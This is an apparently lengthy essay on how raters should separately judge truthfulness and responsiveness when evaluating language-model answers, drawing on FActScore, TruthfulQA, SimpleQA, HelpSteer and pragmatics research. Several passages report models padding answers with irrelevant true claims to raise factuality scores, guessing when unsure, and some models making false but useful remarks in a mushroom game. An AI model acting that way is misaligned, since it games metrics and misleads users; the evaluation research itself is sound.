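"The Matterhorn is 4,874 metres tall. It stands in the Alps, on the border between Switzerland and Italy, above Zermatt on the Swiss side and Breuil-Cervinia on the Italian side. Italians call it Cervino. Edward Whymper's party of seven made the first ascent in 1865, and four of them died on the way down."

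This splits into ten claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It is 4,874 metres tall | false |
| It is in the Alps | true |
| It is on the border between Switzerland and Italy | true |
| It stands above Zermatt | true |
| It stands above Breuil-Cervinia | true |
| Its Italian name is Cervino | true |
| Whymper's party made the first ascent | true |
| The first ascent was in 1865 | true |
| The party had seven members | true |
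| Four of them died on the way down | true |

The answer scores 90%, but the one fact the asker wanted is wrong. The reply "It is 4,478 metres tall and was first climbed in 1856" would score 50%, although the height is correct.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much this matters. They collected long answers to 6,733 questions and had a model make two altered copies of each, one without the most important piece of information and one with that piece made false. For example, in an answer about Geronimo's tribe, "Apache" became "Sioux". The copies with missing information got about the same FActScore as the originals, and the false copies scored only about 5–7% lower. The small drop is expected, because answers to questions with a single correct answer contained about 22 claims on average, so one wrong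 claim lowers the score by about 4.5 percentage points.

Padding an answer with true but irrelevant claims can also raise its precision. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods for improving factual accuracy and found that FActScore, VeriScore and a similar measure called SAFE give credit for such claims. Removing them lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

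One of the five methods trains a model with a reward that includes the term S / (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten gets 9/11, or 0.82, while one with 90 out of 100 gets 90/101, or 0.89. Both are 90% accurate, but the longer one gets a higher value. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies that this method's model wrote.

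### Two scores for truth

One fix is to give important claims more weight. *MAD-Fact* (2025) defines weighted precision as the total weight of the true claims divided by the total weight of all claims. If the false claim about the Matterhorn's height has a weight of 9 and each of the nine true claims has a weight of 1, the long answer scores 9/18, or 50%, instead of 90%.

But an answer with the right height followed by nine false claims about the mountain's history would also score 9/18. The weighted score can't distinguish an answer that misleads the asker only about the height from one that misleads them about everything else. Any other weight would favour one of the two, but choosing it would mean deciding in advance how much the extra claims matter, which is part of what preference labels are supposed to reveal.

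It is better to score the answering claim and the rest of the answer separately. The answering claim is whatever would fully or partly settle the question if it were true, so the rater has already found it when judging responsiveness.

| Answer to "How tall is the Matterhorn?" | Precision | Answering claim | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long answer above | 90% | false | 9 of 9 true |
| The right height and nine false claims | 10% | true | 0 of 9 true |
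| "It is 4,478 metres tall and was first climbed in 1856." | 50% | true | 0 of 1 true |
| "It is between 4,000 and 5,000 metres tall." | 100% | true | none |
| "It is on the border between Switzerland and Italy." | 100% | none | 1 of 1 true |

An answer that gives only the mountain's location, or an abstention such as "I don't know", makes no claim about the mountain's height, so it counts as "none" rather than "false". The fourth answer is vague, but its vagueness has already lowered its responsiveness score and should not also count against its truth.

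Answers to open-ended requests have more than one answering claim. In the answers that Wanner and colleagues collected to such requests, a model rated about 11 of 29 claims as vital. The answering score then becomes the share of vital claims that are correct, which can again hide a serious mistake. Wanner and colleagues therefore add a flag that marks an answer if any vital claim is wrong.

Information the asker didn't request also needs checking. If a model gives the mountain's correct height but adds that the last cable car leaves at eight when it leaves at five, the asker could be stranded on the mountain overnight. A share such as "8 of 9 true" gives this error the same weight as a wrong date for the first ascent. Raters should be able to mark an error as harmful wherever it appears in the answer.

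### Rounded answers

Sometimes a rater can't decide whether a claim is true without going back to the question. Rounded numbers are the most familiar case. If a watch shows 3:08 and its owner says "It's 3:10", whether that is false depends on what the owner was asked.

Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, asked strangers in France for the time. They didn't look at the watches. If nobody rounded, about 20% of the answers should still end in a multiple of five minutes, so they estimated the share of people who round as

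share of rounders = (percentage of answers in multiples of five − 20) / 80

In each of three experiments, they compared two groups.

| Experiment | Group | Rounders |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Male science students in Paris | Watch with hands | 97% |
| | Digital watch | 57% |
| 2. Shoppers in Lille, watches with hands | Plain request for the time | 94% |
| | Asker is setting a watch | 49% |
| 3. Walkers in a Paris park, watches with hands | Asker's appointment is 16–30 minutes away | 97% |
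| | Asker's appointment is at most 14 minutes away | 75% |

More than half of the students with digital watches rounded the time, even though reading out the display takes less effort, so laziness can't explain the rounding. Habit might explain it, but people rounded less when the asker had a use for the exact minute. Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that speakers care more about relevance than about strict truth. Someone who hears a rounded answer usually draws only true conclusions from it, for example that there is plenty of time before a 3:30 appointment. This fits Wilson and Sperber's (2002) argument in *Truthfulness and Relevance* that listeners expect relevance rather than literal truth.

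The experiments show that people adjust their precision to the listener, but not that they give up truth to do so. "It's 3:10" can also mean "It's 3:10, give or take a few minutes", which is true at 3:08. Someone setting a watch would take the same words as exact and set it two minutes fast.

A rater should therefore decide how precise an answer the question calls for, and **mark a rounded figure true if it is that precise**. For a child's school project, "4,500 metres" is a true answer for the height of the Matterhorn. For a surveyor it is false, because the surveyor would take it as exact. "About 4,500 metres" is true for both, but it only partly answers the surveyor's question, so the rater should lower its responsiveness score rather than mark it false.

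The facts are the same in both cases, but the listeners take the number to mean different things. This answers the objection that truth should depend on the facts and not on who is asking. Raters could still stretch the margin to excuse an answer they like. They can avoid this by writing the margin down before they read the answers and applying it to both.

The choice affects any estimate of how people trade truthfulness against responsiveness. Raters who like a convenient round number would seem not to care about truth if the number counts as false, but their preference wouldn't conflict with truth if it counts as true.

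### Questions with a false presupposition

"When did the Matterhorn last erupt?" is based on the false assumption that the Matterhorn is a volcano, so no date can be a true answer. The most useful reply is "It has never erupted, because it isn't a volcano."

When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite replied "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters found the answer plausible and supported, but not true.

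A rater should check what a question assumes before reading the answers. If an assumption is false, the rater treats a correction of it as the answering claim and checks that claim like any other. For responsiveness, the rater records that the correcting answer calls the question unanswerable. The rater should read a short reply such as "In 1865" together with its question, as "The Matterhorn last erupted in 1865", and record it as false.

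Philosophers have disagreed about that last step. Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "The present King of France is bald" is false, since there is no such king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that the question of its truth doesn't arise. Russell's verdict is the practical one for a rater, because anyone who believes the reply about 1865 will have a false belief about the mountain. Those who side with Strawson can note that the question was faulty and analyse these answers separately.

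The rule for crediting corrections should apply only if the mistake in a question leaves it without a true direct answer. This limit addresses another objection, that crediting corrections will teach models to quibble. Someone who asks "How tall is the Matterhorn, in Switzerland?" has overlooked the Italian side, but the height is the same, so the answer doesn't need to mention the border. Denying a true presupposition would not earn credit either, since the rater would record the denial as a false answering claim.

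### True answers that mislead

In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the US Supreme Court considered whether a true statement can be perjury. Samuel Bronston, a film producer, testified under oath in his company's bankruptcy proceedings. A lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and Bronston said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months.

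That was true, but Bronston also had a personal account in Geneva for almost five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, and the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. It held that the perjury law does not cover a literally true but unresponsive answer, even if the witness means to mislead, because it is the lawyer's job to notice the evasion and ask again.

A rater could score this reply in two consistent ways. Read literally, it is true but unresponsive, because it is about the company's account and leaves open whether Bronston had one. If the rater includes the implication that he had none, the reply is responsive, but the implied claim is false. Counting the implication for responsiveness but only the literal words for truth would be a mistake, because a deceptive answer would then get full marks for both.

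Raters already count obvious implications when they judge responsiveness, so they should count them when they judge truth too. When an implied claim is false, they should record it as a false answering claim, mark it as implied, and count the literal statement among the rest. They don't have to decide whether the speaker meant to deceive, because that would be a judgment about honesty.

The Court itself raised the objection that people shouldn't be held responsible for what others read into their words. But it was concerned with criminal punishment and with lawyers who are trained to press a witness. It accepted that in casual conversation a listener might reasonably conclude that Bronston never had a personal account. Someone chatting with a model is closer to that listener than to a lawyer, and may not realise there is more to ask. Raters will still disagree about what some answers imply,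 and anyone who prefers the literal reading can use the mark to restore it.

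## Choosing how the two verdicts combine

A rater who judges responsiveness and truthfulness separately reaches two verdicts on each answer. Picking the better of two answers, or giving a model a single test score, requires a rule for combining the verdicts. The choice of rule matters most when a model can't give an answer that is both responsive and true. If it doesn't know how tall the Matterhorn is, it can guess, talk about something else or say "I don't know", and the rule determines which of these scores best.

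### Four rules

- **Both required:** an answer passes if it is responsive and true, and otherwise fails.
- **Responsiveness, then truth:** all unresponsive answers share last place. Among the rest, true answers beat false ones.
- **Truth, then responsiveness:** a true answer always beats a false one. Responsiveness decides only between answers that are equally true.
- **Weighted sum:** an answer scores w_R·R + w_T·T, so enough of one quality can make up for a lack of the other.

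"I don't know" is not responsive, and it makes no claim about the mountain, so we have to choose whether to count it as true. The table counts it as true (T = 1) because it contains nothing false. The last five columns give each answer's rank, with "=" for a tie.

| Answer | R | T | Both required | Responsiveness, then truth | Truth, then responsiveness | Sum, w_R = 2, w_T = 1 | Sum, w_R = 1, w_T = 2 |
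|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right height | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong height | 1 | 0 | 2= | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| True location | 0 | 1 | 2= | 3= | 2= | 3= | 2= |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | 2= | 3= | 2= | 3= | 2= |
| False location | 0 | 0 | 2= | 3= | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every rule ranks the right height first. Some rank the wrong height second, above admitting ignorance, and others rank it fourth, below it. All of them tie the true location with "I don't know", although "I don't know" at least tells the asker to look elsewhere. Raters can break the tie if they have recorded what each unresponsive answer does instead.

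With a weight of 1 on responsiveness and 2 on truth, the weighted sum gives the same ranking as putting truth first if each answer is simply true or false. The rankings can differ when truth is scored by degree. Suppose an answer gives the right height and nine other claims about the mountain, one of which is false. Its precision is 0.9, so with T = 0.9 its weighted sum is 1 + 2·0.9 = 2.8, compared with 2 for "I don't know". Putting truth first still ranks "I don't know" higher, because its T is 1. For the weighted sum to agree, w_T would have to be more than ten times w_R.

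Raters may follow one of these rules without anyone telling them to, and a weighted sum can misdescribe what they do. Between the wrong height and the true location, a rater who requires both qualities picks each half of the time, because each answer lacks one quality. A rater with equal weights does the same. The two raters differ when they compare the wrong height with the false location: with w_R = w_T = 1, the rater with equal weights picks the wrong height 73% of the time, while the rater who requires both qualities still picks at random. Someone who estimates a trade-off weight from the first pair alone would get the same figure for both raters, although only the rater with equal weights trades one quality for the other.

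### How three benchmarks combine them

TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives each answer two scores. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" qualifies. It is informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. A model that declined every question would be 100% truthful and 0% informative, so the paper also reports how often answers are both truthful and informative.

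| | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Best original model (GPT-3) | 58% | 21% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% |

The model scored 36 points below the person when answers only had to be truthful, and 66 points below when they also had to be useful. In 37% of its answers, the model said nothing false but also nothing useful.

FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, makes responsiveness a precondition. A model answers requests using supplied documents, and other models judge the answers. The judges first disqualify answers that don't adequately address the request, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers. This second verdict concerns support rather than truth. Without the first step, a model could score well with short, evasive answers that leave little to check.

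In the final score, a disqualified answer counts the same as an unsupported one. FACTS Grounding therefore requires answers to be both responsive and supported, even though its judges check these qualities in order. To rank an answer that gives the wrong height above an unresponsive one, a score would have to distinguish between the two failures.

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single agreed answer, and sorts replies into "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". The right height would be "correct" and the wrong height "incorrect". "I don't know" and both replies that give a location would be "not attempted", since they neither give the height nor contradict it. Under TREC's verdicts, an abstention would be "wrong". SimpleQA doesn't count it as an error, but it puts a false statement about the border in the same class as an honest "I don't know".

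Anyone collecting judgments should store the two verdicts and combine them later, because they can apply any of the four rules to the verdicts but usually can't recover the verdicts from a combined score.

### When a guess pays

Many benchmarks report only accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. This rewards the guessing that Kalai and colleagues warn about, because a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for "I don't know".

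To fix this, they propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess with a chance p of being right then scores p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, for example, a wrong answer loses three points.

The trade-off weight sets such a threshold too. Under the weighted sum, the right height scores w_R + w_T, the wrong height w_R and "I don't know" w_T. A guess therefore scores w_R + p·w_T on average, and it beats abstaining if

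p > 1 − w_R/w_T

| Trade-off weight (w_T/w_R) | A guess pays if its chance of being right is above | Equivalent deduction for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 75% | 3 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 |

A rater who gives responsiveness at least as much weight as truth thus rewards guessing at any level of confidence, and so does a rule that requires an answer to be both responsive and true. If truth comes strictly first, even a 1% risk of error makes "I don't know" the better choice, so a model would answer only when it was certain. Of the four rules, only the weighted sum allows a threshold between these extremes, which is a good reason to use it for questions that a model may get wrong. No single weight will suit every question, because a pub quiz and a drug dose need different thresholds.

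The rule can reverse a comparison between real models. In 2025 OpenAI published SimpleQA results for o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. The o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 52%. The o4-mini model is two points ahead on accuracy. But if each correct answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts one, it scores −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

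### Does truth come first?

Philosophers of language have argued about whether truth is one requirement among several or a condition for all the others. Grice observes that people judge a speaker less harshly for being long-winded than for saying something the speaker believes to be false. He tentatively suggests that his other maxims of conversation may apply only if the speaker follows the maxim against saying what one believes to be false. He was firmer about 20 years later, in a passage that Wilson and Sperber quote: "False information is not an inferior kind of information; it just is not information."

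On this view, a rater should give no credit for the wrong height because the asker learns nothing from it, even though it has the form of an answer. This argument supports requiring answers to be both responsive and truthful. Ranking the wrong height below "I don't know" depends on the further premise that a false belief is worse than none.

Wilson and Sperber deny that any maxim of truthfulness governs what people literally say. In one of their examples, about a couple planning a cycling holiday, the remark "Holland is flat" is strictly false because the country has some hills, but it leads the listener to the true conclusion that the cycling will be easy. If a maxim required literal truth, such remarks should strike listeners as violations, but listeners accept them without noticing that they are inexact.

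One reply comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that the standard of precision varies with the conversation. On this view, "Holland is flat" is true enough for cyclists. Wilson and Sperber answer with the sentence "The lecture starts at five o'clock and ends at seven o'clock." An audience will forgive a start ten minutes late but not ten minutes early, and an end ten minutes early but not ten minutes late. A standard that allows the same margin either way can't explain this difference. Other words have no margin at all. A person with a cold who asks for a Kleenex will take any paper tissue, although another brand isn't even approximately a Kleenex.

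Their own explanation is that listeners expect relevance, which increases with what they learn and decreases with the effort of learning it. Listeners draw the conclusions that matter to them and ignore the rest. People going to the lecture need to know when to leave the library and don't care whether the speaker has begun by 5:01.

Wilson and Sperber define relevance so that only genuine gains in knowledge count, and they explicitly agree with Grice that false information is not information, so their argument does not support putting responsiveness first. They disagree with him about whether the literal words must be true or only the message they convey. A rater who counts rounded figures as true when they are precise enough, and also judges obvious implications, is already judging the message. For that rater, 4,874 metres is worthless on either theory, and "about 4,500 metres" may be acceptable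 on both.

Stokke raises a different objection in *Truthfulness and Gricean Cooperation*. Louise asks Thelma, "Are you OK to drive?" Thelma replies, "I haven't been drinking." Louise knows that this is a lie, but still understands that Thelma means "yes". To work that out, Louise has to assume that the reply is meant to answer the question. The maxim of Relation therefore operates even though Louise knows that Thelma has violated Quality, which contradicts Grice's suggestion.

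A defender of Grice could say that Thelma is being relevant without being cooperative. Stokke finds this hard to make sense of, because being relevant here means making the contribution that the conversation calls for. The defender could also fall back on the weaker claim that Louise need only think that Thelma wants to seem truthful, not that she is. But suppose both women know that Thelma has been drinking, and each knows that the other knows. Then Thelma can't hope to seem truthful, but Louise still takes the reply as a "yes".

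Stokke's case shows that people can recognise an answer as an answer while knowing it is false, as raters do when they judge responsiveness separately. It doesn't show that the answer is worth anything. Louise understands Thelma but would be foolish to get into the car. So even if Grice is wrong about how listeners interpret false answers, he could still be right that such answers are worth little.

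### A graded trade-off in speakers

If truth had strict priority, people would never give up any of it to be useful. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, tested this with a model in which a speaker cares about both what the listener believes and what the listener then does. Each remark has the value

U = λ·U_helpful + (1 − λ)·U_honest

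U_honest is +1 for a true remark and −1 for a false one. U_helpful is how well the listener's choice turns out on average. The number λ (lambda) runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about truth, to 1, for one who cares only about usefulness. The higher a remark's value, the more likely a speaker is to choose it.

Consider a false remark with usefulness h and a true remark with usefulness 0. The false one is worth λh − (1 − λ) and the true one 1 − λ. The false remark wins if

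λh − (1 − λ) > 1 − λ
λh > 2(1 − λ)
λ > 2/(2 + h)

λ must be above 0.67 when h = 1 and above 0.4 when h = 3. If the true remark is also useful, h is the difference in usefulness between the two.

In ordinary conversation, a true answer usually helps the person who asked, so the experiments used a situation in which a remark can be true or useful without being both. Participants played the mushroom guide, the role that Liu and colleagues later gave to language models. A mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its pattern. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1. The guide knows these values, but the tourist doesn't. The tourist must take one of three mushrooms after hearing a remark from the guide, such as "Spots are +1".

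Suppose the three mushrooms are red and spotted (worth 1), red and solid (0), and blue and striped (−3). The tourist assumes that any feature the guide hasn't mentioned is worth 0, and usually takes the mushroom that sounds best. A setting in the model controls how reliably the tourist does this, and the following table uses a value of 3.

| Remark | True | Chance of taking the spotted mushroom | Average value of the choice |
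|---|---|---|---|
| "Green is +2" | yes | 33% | −0.67 |
| "Spots are +1" | yes | 91% | 0.77 |
| "Spots are +2" | no | 99.5% | 0.99 |

"Green is +2" is true but useless, since there is no green mushroom to take. The exaggeration "Spots are +2" is false but 1.65 more useful, so a guide with λ above 0.55 would choose it instead. But "Spots are +1" is true and only 0.21 less useful than the exaggeration, so a guide would need a λ above 0.90 to prefer the exaggeration.

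In the first experiment, participants chose among 30 remarks, one for each combination of six features and five values. In the second, they saw a single remark and used a slider to show how willing they would be to say it rather than stay silent. Some participants received instructions that stressed truth or usefulness. *Signaling Bandits*, an implementation of the model in the code library Linglib, lists the best-fitting λ for each group. The last column converts λ into 2(1 − λ)/λ, the extra usefulness a false remark must have to match a true one. This quantity corresponds to the trade-off weight, with usefulness in place of responsiveness.

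| Experiment | Emphasis | λ | Extra usefulness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a remark | Truth | 0.35 | 3.7 |
| | None | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| | Usefulness | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 2. Speak or stay silent | Truth | 0.15 | 11.3 |
| | None | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| | Usefulness | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Sumers and colleagues conclude that participants made a graded trade-off between the two qualities and did not put either strictly first. Without instructions to favour one, λ was well away from 0 and 1, but such instructions had a large effect. In the second experiment, participants told to emphasise usefulness needed a gain of only 0.22, while those told to emphasise truth would have needed 11.3, which is impossible when every mushroom is worth between −3 and 3.

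The last column needs careful interpretation for the second experiment, because the alternative there was silence. If silence scores 0 for honesty, midway between a truth and a falsehood, then a false remark scores one point below the alternative instead of two, and the extra usefulness needed to offset that is half the figure in the table. "I don't know" also has to be given a score. TruthfulQA counts it as fully true, which makes a guess harder to justify than if it were scored midway.

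Linglib reads too much into relevance theory, Wilson and Sperber's account, when it treats the theory as predicting λ = 1, which the experiments would refute. "Spots are +2" leaves the tourist with a false belief about spots, and Wilson and Sperber don't count false beliefs as gains. The results do count against both the view that speakers consider only the listener's next choice and the view that they never say anything false.

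Simulations show why a speaker might stay truthful even when a falsehood would work better. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) used a game with coloured shapes that had the same values. One simulated speaker picked true remarks at random, and another chose remarks only for their effect on the listener's present choice.

| Speaker | True remarks | Value of the listener's present choice | Value across all possible choices |
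|---|---|---|---|
| Picks true remarks at random | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Maximises the present choice | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The second speaker more than doubled the value of the present choice, mostly by saying false things. But listeners who used those beliefs in other choices did slightly worse than those who had heard random truths. The simulated speaker became more truthful when it took a larger set of choices into account. Someone who grades an answer by whether it helped once can therefore overrate a falsehood that will mislead the asker later.

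### Language models in the same game

Liu and colleagues gave the mushroom game to seven language models, among them GPT-4 Turbo, Mixtral and LLaMA 2. All are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. For two of the models, they compared versions from before and after RLHF. When the models chose among 30 remarks, the RLHF versions were more truthful and more helpful. This is weak evidence that preference labels reward both qualities, because the RLHF versions had also learned to follow instructions, and that alone could explain the improvement.

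Asking the models to reason before they answered made most of them more helpful, but often less truthful. λ rose from 0.50 to 0.85 for the chat-trained version of Mixtral and from 0.68 to 0.90 for that of LLaMA 2. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo stayed at about a third. Every remark they made was true and they were still generally helpful, so the other models did not have to sacrifice truth to be helpful. The written reasoning of LLaMA and Mixtral focused on helping the tourist, which may have made their answers less accurate.

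In the second game, GPT-4 Turbo refused to make false remarks, however useful, unless the prompt told it to focus on helpfulness. With that prompt, it accepted more of them as their usefulness grew, much as people did without it. When Liu and colleagues replaced the mushrooms with houses and restaurant meals, the GPT models without written reasoning valued honesty almost exclusively. A value of λ measured in one task and under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere.

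### Speakers and raters

These experiments measured how people and models decide what to say, whereas a rater decides which of two existing answers is better. Three differences between these tasks make it risky to apply the experiments' λ to raters.

The guides always knew when they were saying something false, but raters often can't tell when an answer is false. We therefore can't infer λ from raters' choices unless we know which errors they noticed.

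Guides and raters also differ in their responsibility for a falsehood. Guides who exaggerate are deceiving a tourist, and some of their reluctance may come from a dislike of lying. Raters who choose a false answer over a disclaimer aren't lying, because someone else wrote the answer. That might make them more tolerant of falsehood, or they might be less tolerant if they imagine relying on the answer themselves.

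The mismatch between usefulness and responsiveness is more serious. "Spots are +2" is false but useful because it leads the tourist to the right mushroom. A wrong height for the Matterhorn is responsive but not useful, unless the asker needs only a rough figure. It would score low on both terms of the guides' model, and even a speaker with λ = 1 would have no reason to give it. The mushroom game did not measure the behavior of raters who reward the wrong height for its responsiveness.

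Studies of people who receive information come closer to the rater's position. Altay and Mercier (2020) ran two online experiments with 801 people and concluded, in the words of their title, that *Relevance Is Socially Rewarded, But Not at the Price of Accuracy*. That fits a rule that credits relevance only once an answer is accurate enough. But they studied people's reputations as sources of information, and a rater comparing two anonymous answers has no reputation to consider.

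Participants in *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* also took the position of the person asking, and the paper notes that people giving answers may judge relevance differently. Its measure depends only on how much an answer changes the listener's beliefs, whether or not the answer is true. By that measure, 4,874 metres is as relevant as 4,478 to someone who believes whichever figure they hear.

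## Writing the rating instructions

Raters asked to "pick the better answer" must each decide what "better" means. Written instructions can define it, but they also change what the labels measure. If raters are told to put truth first and they choose the true answers, their labels show that they followed the instructions, not how much they care about truth.

Whoever writes the instructions has to decide whether to ask raters for one verdict or several, and whether to tell them if responsiveness or truthfulness matters more. The writer also has to decide whether raters will judge answers singly or in pairs, whether they will rate whole answers or individual sentences, and whether fact-checking is required or optional.

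### One verdict or several

An overall verdict takes little time, and it is the only kind that makes a rater trade responsiveness against truthfulness. Separate verdicts on the two qualities show how the rater saw the answers, but not which quality mattered more. Estimating the trade-off weight requires both kinds of verdict, because the separate verdicts supply the perceived differences ΔR′ and ΔT′ in the Bradley–Terry formula and the overall choices provide the information about the weights.

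Separate verdicts help only if each covers a single quality, and some widely used definitions cover more than one. In *HelpSteer* (2023), the chip company NVIDIA had people score answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A correct answer had to be free of mistakes and cover "everything required in the instruction", so a low score could mean that an answer was false or that it was incomplete. *CDR-Bench* (2026) gives the definition from the next version of the dataset as "pertinent facts without errors", and the word "pertinent" again makes responsiveness part of correctness.

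Raters can agree closely on a score even when it combines two qualities. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases, and agreement rose to 0.71 for helpfulness and 0.72 for correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement on coherence, which has less to do with facts, reached only 0.39.

A definition can also contain an implicit rule for ranking the qualities. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reuses rating templates from an earlier dataset, UltraFeedback. It gives them to a language model, but the wording would suit people too. On the five-point scale for helpfulness, 1 means "severely incorrect", 2 "partially incorrect" and 3 "correct", while 4 and 5 are for correct answers that are especially informative. The scale therefore ranks answers by truth first and then ranks the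 correct ones by informativeness, which builds the rule "truth, then responsiveness" into a single score.

| Answer | HelpSteer's correctness | UltraFeedback's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Right height | meets both conditions | 3 or more |
| Wrong height | fails on facts | 1 |
| True location | fails on coverage | no level fits |
| False location | fails on both | 1 |

The same templates also include separate scales for instruction following, truthfulness and honesty. An answer that confidently states the wrong height could get 5 for instruction following and 1 on each of the other three scales. Anyone who averages the four scores therefore counts truth three times and responsiveness once, perhaps without intending to.

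Written explanations can also show why raters preferred one answer overall. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters explained each preference in one or two sentences, and 49.4% of the explanations contained words associated with correctness. But a rater who cared about truth may not have mentioned it in such a short explanation. The previous dataset, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), had no such limit, and its explanations were more than twice as long and mentioned every quality more often.

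Instructions also affect the explanations raters write. NVIDIA told its raters to focus on the "substance" of answers, and only 5.9% of the explanations in *HelpSteer2-Preference* mentioned matters of style such as politeness. The paper describes this as a sign that the guidance worked. The guidance may have changed which answers raters preferred, or only the reasons they wrote down.

### Saying which quality matters more

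For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI instructed raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

The second set of instructions had an exception that let an answer win if it was "much more helpful" and "only slightly less truthful / harmless", and if the task did not involve high stakes, such as medical or legal advice. Under this rule, "4,480 metres" should beat an answer that gives only the Matterhorn's location. It is less clear whether "4,874 metres" should, because the rater has to decide whether an error of 396 metres is slight. For borderline cases, the instructions told raters to imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

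A rule like this produces labels that fit a developer's policy but are weak evidence of the raters' own values. Instructions alone can greatly change how raters weigh responsiveness against truthfulness, as they did in the mushroom experiments. A single trade-off weight estimated from OpenAI's pooled training and evaluation labels would describe neither set.

A newer protocol makes correctness the main criterion. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) studied whether models stick to a correct answer when the prompt contains a misleading hint. They also had people compare answers to check an automatic scorer. The raters saw the reference answer and could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties.

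The raters' choices matched the scorer's in 94.9% of 1,500 comparisons. That is a good result for a scoring check, but the raters had a reference answer, so they didn't have to work out the correct answer themselves, which is the hardest part. They declared ties in 36.5% of comparisons, as expected when two answers often reach the same result and style hardly counts.

This priority doesn't resolve the conflict between responsiveness and truth, because "correct" here means giving the right result, which requires both. If a question asks for a height, an answer with the wrong height and an answer with the true location would both fail, and the rater could mark them "both bad / cannot judge". That label also combines two cases worth keeping separate, a pair of bad answers and a pair the rater couldn't assess.

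Developers who want a model to follow a particular policy should tell raters whether responsiveness or truthfulness takes priority and give examples of borderline cases. Researchers who want to know how raters weigh the two qualities should define both without ranking them.

### Pairs or single answers

Many developers ask people to compare two answers because they expect this to be more reliable than scoring one answer at a time. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students and 720 pairs of answers. Each student scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5 and, in a separate session, chose between the same answers in pairs. Two students judged each item.

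Two students made the same choice for 59% of the pairs. When Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out preferences from the single scores, two students agreed 54% of the time. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice, agreement was 86% for the single scores and 81% for the paired choices, so neither format had a clear advantage.

A student's preferences in the two formats matched only 60% of the time, hardly more often than two different students' preferences matched when both saw pairs. In 28% of cases one format gave a winner and the other a tie, and in 12% the student's preference reversed. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. But no student judged the same answers twice in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain part of the mismatch. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, and students may have changed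 their minds about what it meant.

Raters agreed more on pairs than on single answers in a study with defined criteria. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) paid 420 people to compare long answers on seven criteria, such as which was "easier to follow". After allowing for unreliable workers, agreement was 0.41 for pairs and 0.21 for single answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The single-answer test covered only 47 answers.

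Raters need a pair of answers to make an overall choice, because choosing one means giving up the other, but they can judge the truth of each answer on its own. If they report only that two answers are equally truthful, both could be right or both wrong. It is better to have them record whether each answer is true and then compare the records.

### Whole answers or sentences

Whether raters should judge whole answers or single sentences depends on the quality being rated. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected three answers to each of 100 questions that patients had asked on a health app, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Six other physicians rated the answers for correctness (whether an answer fits current medical knowledge) and relevance (whether it addresses the question). They rated some answers as wholes and others sentence by sentence, with three physicians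 per answer.

The agreement measure was Randolph's kappa. With three categories it is

κ = (p − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

where p is the share of cases in which two raters agree. The last two columns convert κ back into p.

| Quality | κ, whole answers | κ, sentences | Agreement, whole answers | Agreement, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 83% | 93% |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 81% | 55% |

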